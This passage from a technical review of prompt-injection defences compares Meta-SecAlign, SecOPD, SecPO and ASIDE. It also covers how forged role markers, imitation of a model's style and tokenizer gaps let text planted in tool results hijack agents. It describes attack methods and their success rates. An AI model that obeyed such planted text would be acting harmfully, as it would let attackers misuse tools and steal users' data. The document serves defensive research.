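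Meta-SecAlign can be tested with less compute because the defence is an adapter, a small set of added weights whose strength an operator can adjust without retraining. As the strength rises, the attack success rate (ASR) falls and average utility hardly changes. Plotting missing and repeated calls at each setting would show whether tool calling recovers along with resistance to injection.

### Adaptive attacks

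The AgentDojo figures above come from a fixed attack, which uses the same wording against every model. An *adaptive attack* adjusts the planted text to the particular model and defence. An earlier version of the Meta-SecAlign paper tested no optimisation-based attacks and predicted that they would succeed much more often.

Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign with an attack that uses the model's internal gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes a planted instruction more effective. Meta-SecAlign's training lowered the attack's success rate on 208 general tasks from 98.1% for the undefended model to 47.1%. Fixed attacks on the same tasks had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign only 0.5% of the time.

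This attack requires access to the model's weights, which the researchers call an unrealistically strong assumption. But anyone can obtain Meta-SecAlign's weights, so an attacker who knows that a company uses the published model could prepare the text on a private copy. In *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues reply that such attacks produce unreadable strings, which a simple classifier can catch, but this does not cover attacks written in ordinary language.

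PISmith, a stronger readable attack, trains a separate language model to write injections against one chosen target. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) applied Meta-SecAlign's recipe to Qwen3.6-27B and attacked the resulting model on SEP. A set of fixed attacks succeeded on 28.9% of tasks, and a basic adaptive attack on 5.5%. PISmith, with ten attempts per task, succeeded on 94.0%, compared with 97.9% for the undefended model. An adaptive attack is therefore not necessarily a strong test, since the basic one was weaker than the fixed attacks.

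Chen and colleagues do not present Meta-SecAlign as a defence against attempts to extract data. They treat their comparisons with GPT-5 and Gemini as reference points only, because a commercial service may include hidden filters and uses its own tool interface.

### Successors in 2026

Two methods from overlapping groups at Berkeley keep the `input` role and change the training. Both rely on the fact that the developer adds the injected instructions during training and so also has the clean version of every prompt. The undefended model's behaviour on the clean prompt shows what a secure model should do with the attacked one.

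*SecOPD*, published in August 2026, uses this to grade individual tokens. DPO labels a whole answer as good or bad, which works poorly when a model gives the user a recipe and then goes on to discuss yoga. In SecOPD, the model in training writes an answer to the attacked prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, which receives only the clean prompt, then scores each token:

```
feedback for a token = log probability from the frozen copy (clean prompt)
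                     − log probability from the model in training (attacked prompt)
```

Tokens of the recipe are likely under both prompts, so training keeps them. Tokens about yoga are very unlikely under the clean prompt, so training lowers their probability. For Qwen3.6-27B, Peng and colleagues report an attack success rate of 9.0% under PISmith, compared with 61.2% for a model trained with one score per answer. The finer feedback therefore seems to account for much of the gain.

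AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign's recipe. On SEP, PISmith broke one of the two ten times as often as the other, so a developer who relied on the AgentDojo test would wrongly consider them about equally secure.

*SecPO*, from October 2026, keeps the preference pairs but changes the loss. In DPO, π_ref is the undefended model's probability for each answer given the attacked prompt, so the loss keeps the new model close to an insecure one. SecPO changes only the two π_ref terms, replacing them with the undefended model's probabilities given the *clean* prompt.

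The effect is to keep training on the examples that matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the undefended model gives these log probabilities:

| Prompt | Answer to the user | Answer to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | −60 | −20 |
| Clean | −20 | −120 |

Under DPO, the bracket starts at zero and the pair has a weight of 0.5. Once training has raised the answer to the user by 30 and lowered the answer to the attacker by 30, the bracket is 60 and the weight is about 0.002. The model has practically stopped learning from this pair, although the answer to the user has only reached −30 and the answer to the attacker is at −50.

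Under SecPO the bracket starts at −140. After the same amount of progress it is −80, and the weight is still almost 1, so the model keeps learning from the pair. For an example in which the injection never influenced the undefended model, the bracket starts near zero under either loss, so the example gets no such extra weight. In a real training run on Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the average log probability of the insecure answers to about −400 and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

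Chen and colleagues combine this loss with *adversarial training*. An attacker model proposes an injection, the model in training responds, a judge scores the response, and the attacker tries again, for up to 240 candidates per example. The model then trains on the strongest injection. Training on stronger attacks reduced ASR by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign across three adaptive attacks, and the new loss reduced it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with DPO.

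The resulting version of Qwen3.6-27B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.8% on AgentDojo when the attacker had 800 attempts at each task, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The researchers found no noticeable loss of utility on nine benchmarks that include tool calling, so broken tool calls probably don't explain the low ASR. The highest ASR among three adaptive attacks was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign.

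These are large improvements, but attackers have overcome each earlier defence in this line, and nobody outside the group has yet reported a comparable attack on the new models. Chen and colleagues also assume a correct template and a message-formatting library that never lets untrusted text leave its role. If a deployment puts tool results in the user's message, as LM Studio does for models without a tool role, the 8.8% figure no longer applies.

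## Experiments and audits on role markers

Defences such as StruQ and Meta-SecAlign assume that untrusted data cannot leave its slot. In practice, this depends on which cues a model uses to tell who is speaking. Suppose the weather report for Casablanca contains text that imitates a new user message. The text can copy the style of a user's request, and it can also include the characters of the template's marker. If the tokenizer turns those characters into the marker's reserved token, the model receives the same token id that opens a genuine message.

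An attacker who edits a weather report controls its style and characters, but whoever runs the model decides which token ids those characters become. A correct tokenizer setup therefore helps only to the extent that the model relies on the ids.

### Style and the perceived role

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer the role of text mainly from its style. Their evidence comes from *role probes*, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations which role the model assigns to each token.

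Ye and colleagues trained a probe that outputs, for each token, a probability for every role. They took 250 passages of web text and placed each one between the markers of five roles in turn (system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool). Because the passage was identical in all five versions, the probe could learn only how the markers change the activations of the text between them. A probe trained on ordinary conversations couldn't separate the effect of the markers from the effect of the style, because user messages both sit between user markers and sound like users.

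They then applied the probe to three versions of a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The table shows the average probability the probe gave to "private reasoning" for the model's actual reasoning text.

| Markers in the conversation | Probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| One pair of user markers around everything | 85% |

In the last version, the probe gave the same text only a 2% probability of coming from the user. A larger test with 200 conversations and four open models had a similar result. When user messages were placed between tool markers, the probes still gave them a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user, and never more than a 20% probability of coming from a tool.

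The markers had some effect. For gpt-oss-20b, the user probability was 99.7% with correct markers and 87.6% with tool markers. The wrapper also enclosed a whole conversation, so much of the text was far from the only real marker. A marker directly before a short instruction might have a larger effect, but these experiments did not test that.

The probe's output predicts behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent based on gpt-oss-20b send out a private file, the command stayed the same and the text around it varied. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe scored the command as least like user text, and 70% in the group where it scored the command as most like user text. In a separate test, attacks that planted text in the style of the model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. When another model rewrote the text in ordinary prose but kept the argument, the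 success rate fell to 10%.

Position, like style, can outweigh a marker. In gpt-oss-20b, the probability of the system role depended mostly on where the text appeared. Untagged text at the start of a sequence scored close to 100%, while a correctly marked system message that began at token 100 scored about 5%. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why long system prompts lose their priority over what the user writes.

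### The same text as different tokens

Experiments that remove a marker cannot separate the effect of its characters from that of its token id. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by keeping the prompt identical byte for byte and changing only the token ids. In Qwen3, the twelve characters that open a message can reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones.

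In each test case, a tool result contained an imitation of a new message in the model's own template. The main experiment had four conditions:

| Condition | Forged markers | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Reserved ids | None |
| Split | Ordinary tokens | 7 to 33 |
| Matched | Reserved ids | As many as in Split, from ordinary words cut into smaller pieces |
| Plain | None, only role names in plain words | Not applicable |

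The Matched condition is there because splitting a marker does two things. It removes the reserved id and it lengthens the prompt, and unusual token sequences can change a model's behaviour by themselves. Split and Matched have the same text and the same number of tokens, so the difference between them isolates the reserved ids. Zhan and colleagues call it the *identity gap*:

```
identity gap = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)
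```

The experiment used 400 InjecAgent cases for each of the benchmark's two attack types, direct harm and data stealing, and ran each case three to five times. An attack counted as successful if the model's next output called the attacker's tool. The first four columns of figures below are for direct harm.

| Model | Matched | Split | Plain | Identity gap | Gap, data stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
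| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 | 39.3 |

On three of the four model families, the reserved ids raised the attacker's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. The extra tokens made almost no difference, since Reserved and Matched were never more than 1.7 points apart. Their position also mattered little. When the researchers moved them right next to the marker, Llama-3.1's gap on direct harm shrank to 44 points in one arrangement, but the other large gaps barely changed.

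On Qwen3-8B, unlike the other models, the attack still succeeded three times out of four with split markers, far more often than with plain words, so this model recognised the marker from its characters. Changing the case of one letter in the split marker lowered the attack success rate by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and by less than 10 on every other model. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, a split marker was less effective than no marker.

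The 8-point figure for Qwen3-8B depends on the wording of the imitation. With two other forged messages, its gap was about zero and 18.8 points, while Llama-3.1's was 55 and 62 points. The gap was smaller on AgentDojo than on InjecAgent for every model tested except Qwen3-8B, whose gap was slightly larger. Across AgentDojo's 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 18 points for Qwen3-32B on direct harm in InjecAgent. Attacks succeeded less often on AgentDojo to begin with, and the gap can't exceed the ASR in the Matched condition. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Llama-3.1's ASR was 19.1% in the Matched condition and 6.7% in the Split condition, so the reserved ids still accounted for most of the successes.

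#### What reasoning adds

Qwen3-8B normally reasons before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned reasoning off, ASR on direct harm rose slightly in the conditions with reserved ids but fell from 75.3% to 35.8% with split markers, so the identity gap widened from 8 to 50 points. In Qwen3-32B, the gap widened from about 18 to 35 points. The model seems to act on a reserved marker directly, but with a split marker it has to work out from the characters that a new message has begun, and it often does this in its reasoning.

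With split markers and no reasoning, the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs with no tool call rose from 25% to 64%, so the failed attacks do not show that the model detected anything suspicious. For someone who runs this model without reasoning to save tokens, the encoding of tool results matters much more than one would expect from the 8-point figure.

#### The marker's vector and instruction tuning

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether the attack depends on the marker's learned vector. They kept the token sequence the same and replaced the vector at each forged marker. On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with the original vector, 96.1% with the vector of a different reserved token, and 58.4% with the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell the marker. The attack on Llama-3.1 therefore does not require this particular marker's vector, but it is much less effective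 with the average.

The preference for reserved markers appears to come from post-training. Models without post-training do not end their turns properly, so the researchers could not count their tool calls. Instead, they started a tool call for the model and compared its scores for the attacker's tool and the user's tool as the next word. The table shows how much more the model favoured the attacker's tool with the reserved marker than with the split marker, in logits (the raw scores that determine each token's probability).

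| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

None of the base models clearly favoured the reserved marker, but all three tuned versions did. This is probably because reserved markers appear in post-training only where a real message begins or ends, so the model learns to treat them as genuine message boundaries. If so, training a model on its template also makes forged reserved markers more effective. The size of the change varies greatly, and three pairs of models are too few to determine why.

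#### Why an earlier study found no effect

Earlier in 2026, Deng and colleagues compared reserved and split markers on Qwen3-8B and found almost no difference. The probability of the attacker's tool call went from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack relies on tag-like syntax.

Zhan and colleagues repeated that measurement on their own cases, with the same rule for splitting markers (one token per character). On Qwen3-8B, the probability fell from 99.998% to 99.860%, which reproduces the null result. On Llama-3.1, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. But when Qwen3-8B generated its answer freely, the same split lowered the attack's success rate by 54 points. They conclude that the earlier measure was saturated, because it was already above 99% in every case it covered.

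Their measurement method may be another reason. They wrote the opening of a tool call for the model and checked which tool it would name. This skips the model's reasoning and its decision whether to call a tool at all, the stages where many attacks with split markers seem to fail. As in the experiments on wording, a test that examines only the choice of tool can miss a large change in how often the model calls tools.

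### How both findings can hold

The identity gap is large in three model families. Because the text is the same in both conditions, style alone does not decide the role in those families, contrary to what the strongest statements by Ye and colleagues imply. Style can still be enough to mislead a model, and a genuine marker around the text often fails to prevent this. Llama-3.1 called the attacker's tool in half of the cases where the planted text had no template markers.

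The two experiments also use markers differently. Ye and colleagues tested one genuine marker against the conflicting style of a long text, whereas Zhan and colleagues combined a forged marker with a style that suggested the same role. Qwen3 is the only model family in both papers, and it is the one in which Zhan and colleagues found that the characters of the marker mattered most. Some of what counts as style may also be differences in token ids. In gpt-oss-20b, private reasoning starts directly after a marker, so its first word has no space before it and gets a different id from the same word in mid-sentence. The probe responds only to the version without the space.

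A next step would be to run role probes on the byte-identical prompts. If the probes classify the planted instruction more strongly as user text when the forged marker has its reserved id, the ids and the style feed the same internal signal. If the probes' output stays the same while the attack success rate changes, the ids must act in some other way.

Role labels can affect behaviour even when the content stays fixed. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and then repeated it, byte for byte, as a user message, a tool result or a memory entry in the system message. Models explicitly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was repeated in one of these outside sources, a significant increase in 10 of 12 settings. Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so it is fairer to compare the outside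 sources with each other, since each repeats the claim once. For Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic, a memory entry raised the rejection rate by 87 points and a tool result by only 3. Each setting had just 30 problems, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested style and marker text separately by asking models whether a snippet came from a tool. In one test, a single message contained the text of several real messages, so only the content was misleading. In the other, the messages consisted of random web text and forged markers, so only the markers were misleading. Forged markers misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was misled more often by content. The results show that models weigh these cues differently, but they don't establish a fixed ratio for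 any one model, because they change with the wording of the question.

Edelman and colleagues also tested both cues together against commercial models. They encoded the forged markers as ordinary text, without reserved ids. The attacker's tasks came from the same pool as the user's, so the models had no reason to refuse them as harmful. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 carried out the attacker's task every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most resistant of the six models, did so in 72.5% of cases. Repairs at the tokenizer, such as keeping reserved ids out of tool results, would stop many attacks of this type on Llama-3.1 or GLM-4.5, but they would not have stopped these.

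### The tokenizer option that misses tool markers

Hugging Face's tokenizers have a `split_special_tokens` option that encodes the characters of a reserved marker as ordinary tokens. Many servers probably run without it. In a test of vLLM 0.11.0, Zhan and colleagues put six markers inside user messages and tool results, and all six reached the model as reserved ids.

They also tested the option's coverage on the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers load without custom code. They encoded each added token's text with the option on and off, and counted the token as missed if both runs gave the same single id. The 400 models had 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the models, the option missed at least one token that marks tool calls, tool results or private reasoning.

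The cause is a flag in the configuration file that declares each added token special or not. The option applies only to tokens declared special, which nearly always include role markers but often exclude tool markers. Developers probably leave tool markers out because software commonly drops special tokens when it converts a model's output to text, and the parser needs to find the tool-call tags in that text.

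| Model | Tool and reasoning markers the option misses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 | 10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7 |
| Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Seed-OSS-36B | 6 each |
| Llama-3.1, Llama-3.3, gpt-oss | 0 |

Zhan and colleagues counted a token only if text inside a message could produce its id. On the four models they tested, forged blocks made only from the missed tokens had identity gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points. These blocks had an attack success rate 18 to 51 points lower than a forged system message. The omission is therefore less serious than leaving the role markers exposed, but it affects the channel through which agents read third-party text.

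#### Encoding untrusted text separately

Software can prevent forged role markers from becoming reserved tokens by tokenizing trusted and untrusted text separately. It first labels the parts of the prompt that come from outside. It encodes the template and trusted messages as usual, and encodes the outside text with a copy of the tokenizer that does not convert markers into reserved ids. It must then join the lists of token ids rather than the text, because the ordinary tokenizer would convert any forged markers in the joined text into reserved ids. Kimi K3's official software, which encodes a conversation piece by piece, follows the same principle.

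One faulty version of this repair calls the tokenizer's inner encoding function directly. This also avoids the search for markers, but it drops leading spaces and returns nothing for an emoji. A developer who tests it only on the markers will not notice these faults. In Kimi K2, the ids of the five tool markers are inside the ordinary vocabulary, so normal encoding could still produce them. Zhan and colleagues therefore wrote an encoder for that model that finds the shortest encoding without those ids.

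Separate encoding preserves the text, unlike a filter that deletes markers, such as Meta-SecAlign's, so an agent can still read a manual about chat templates. It changed no tokens in 545 ordinary tool outputs from AgentDojo. Agents completed 69.0% of 57 legitimate tasks with separate encoding and 64.9% without it, a difference well within chance, although the test was too small to rule out a moderate loss. Determined attackers can still recover most of the attack's lost effect with text that contains no reserved token.

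People who use a model through a hosted service usually can't change any of this, because the provider runs the tokenizer, but they control how their application builds its messages.

### Escaping in application templates

Many applications fill in their own template before the chat template runs. Handlebars, a common language for such templates, is the default prompt-template format in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI applications. In Handlebars, double braces insert a value with HTML special characters escaped, so an opening angle bracket becomes `&lt;`, while triple braces insert the value unchanged. The documentation presents double braces as the safe default, which they are for web pages.

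*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examined whether it is also true for prompts. The first part of the study, which needed no model, checked which role markers from several formats come through the escaping unchanged. The second part ran 5,760 trials on four models, with 16 application scenarios such as summarising documents or answering support tickets. The table shows how often planted text made GPT-4o mini abandon its task.

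| Markers in the planted text | Share that survives escaping | ASR, unescaped | ASR, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style tags | None | 94% | 75% |
| ChatML, an early OpenAI format | None | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | One third | 33% | 0% |
| Markdown headings | All | 88% | 88% |
| "Human:" and "Assistant:" | All | 100% | 100% |
| No markers | Not applicable | 88% | 90% |

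Escaping rewrites angle brackets but leaves square brackets, colons and hash signs unchanged, so it protects only formats whose markers happen to use angle brackets. The average over all formats, which fell from 68% to 54%, hides this difference.

The choice of model mattered more than escaping the markers. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the planted text, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini followed it in more than 90% of trials with or without escaping. A plain instruction with no markers already diverted these two models, so escaping the markers could hardly help. For each figure in the table, Rashidi ran only 16 scenarios, three times each.

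In this experiment, the application sent the whole conversation as one user message, and the markers reached the model as ordinary text. Rashidi therefore expects escaping to matter more on servers that turn markers into reserved tokens. The identity gaps on Llama-3.1 and GLM-4.5 support this. Escaping changes the characters that the tokenizer matches, so it would also prevent the marker from becoming a reserved id, but a reserved marker written in square brackets would still get through.

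Developers are safest leaving role markers out of application templates. If the application passes the instructions and the document as separate messages, the chat template adds the markers and the server can identify the untrusted text. If everything has to go into one string, Rashidi advises neutralising the markers of the format in use. HTML escaping can stay on as an extra precaution, but it also rewrites every angle bracket in any source file the model has to read.

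The format of tool results can also accidentally affect whether a model follows forged messages. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a plain-text data format, and escapes some characters. Edelman and colleagues could not get Claude Opus 5 to follow their forged messages in that format. After they changed the tool results to JSON, with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, Opus 5 carried out injected tasks 84% as often as it did when the user asked for them. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable with both formats.

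### Separating roles inside the model

Training a model to ignore forged messages may protect it only against the cue that appears in the training data. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content and another to resist forged markers, then measured how often each version named the correct source of a snippet.

| Test | Original | Trained against misleading content | Trained against forged markers |
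|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other forged markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

A small transformer that they constructed by hand shows why this can happen. It finds the current role by giving each role word in the prompt a score and reading the word with the highest one:

```
score = κ × position + β × (1 + real + η × forged)
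```

Here, "real" is 1 if a genuine marker comes just before the role word, and "forged" is 1 if an imitation does. The factor κ gives more weight to recent words, and β, which is much larger, gives more weight to words that follow a marker. When η = 0, imitations have no effect and the model is always right; when η = 1, they have as much effect as genuine markers. If the training data contains no imitations, "forged" is always 0 and η does not affect any output, so the safe and vulnerable models fit the data equally well. Adding examples with misleading content does not help, because η does not affect the outputs for those either.

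This suggests that a developer should train against misleading content and forged markers together, then test on forms of each that were not in the training data. The experiment did not include a model trained on both.

#### Detecting a mistaken role

The server can always identify which text came from a tool, so it can compare the true role with the one the model appears to assign. Asking the model is unreliable because planted text can include instructions on how to answer. Edelman and colleagues used role probes instead. They trained the probes on conversations made entirely of random tokens, which contain no style to learn from. They then flagged a tool result if the probes classified any token in it as coming from a role other than tool.

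On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, these probes detected more than 99% of the injections that had succeeded at least once, without flagging any ordinary tool result in the test. Probes trained on single messages, as in Ye and colleagues, did worse. The method requires access to the model's activations, and it only detects injections whose source the model misidentifies. It misses cases where the model correctly identifies an instruction as coming from a web page but follows it anyway.

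#### Separate embeddings for instructions and data

A more basic change is to give the same word a different vector depending on where it comes from. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, do this with a fixed rotation. The software labels each token as instruction or data. Instruction tokens keep their normal vectors. For data tokens, the model takes the numbers in the vector two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

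```
(a, b) → (−b, a)
```

The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at a right angle to it, since a × (−b) + b × a = 0. The change adds no parameters, but an existing model needs some further training to use it. Zverev and colleagues trained on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples that contained no attacks.

The ASIDE paper compared its method with a standard model that had the same training and reserved tokens around its instructions and data. On a test of whether models follow an instruction in the instruction part but ignore it in the data, ASIDE scored 12 to 44 points higher across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On four sets of indirect prompt injections, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. The models were about as useful as before.

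ISE, an earlier method, adds a learned vector to each data token instead of rotating it, and it brought almost no improvement in the same tests. A possible reason is that ISE's separation of instructions from data weakens in later layers. In probing tests, a simple classifier could separate the two perfectly at the first layer with either method, but its accuracy later dropped to about the level of the standard model with ISE and remained higher with ASIDE. Zverev and colleagues also gave the planted instructions unrotated vectors in an otherwise unchanged ASIDE model, and the model followed them almost twice as often, so the rotation itself provides at least part of the protection.

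In principle, this approach also deals with forged reserved markers. A marker inside a tool result would be data, so the model would receive its rotated vector instead of the one it was trained to treat as a real marker. But Edelman and colleagues note that the papers proposing such changes, including ISE, did not test forged markers. ASIDE's experiments also use a single exchange with two kinds of text, whereas an agent has at least four roles and many turns. And rotation reduces the influence of the content without removing it, since the ASR is still 28% to 36% on the two harder sets.

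*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further, arguing that perfect prevention is impossible in models that use the same embeddings for instructions and data and have no enforced separation. The last condition is important. The hand-built transformer identifies every role correctly with η = 0 despite using one set of embeddings, because genuine markers cannot occur inside a message. Reserved tokens can provide this separation if the tokenizer protects them and the model relies on them alone to identify roles. Current models also rely on other cues, and even a model that correctly identifies an instruction's source must still decide whether to follow it.
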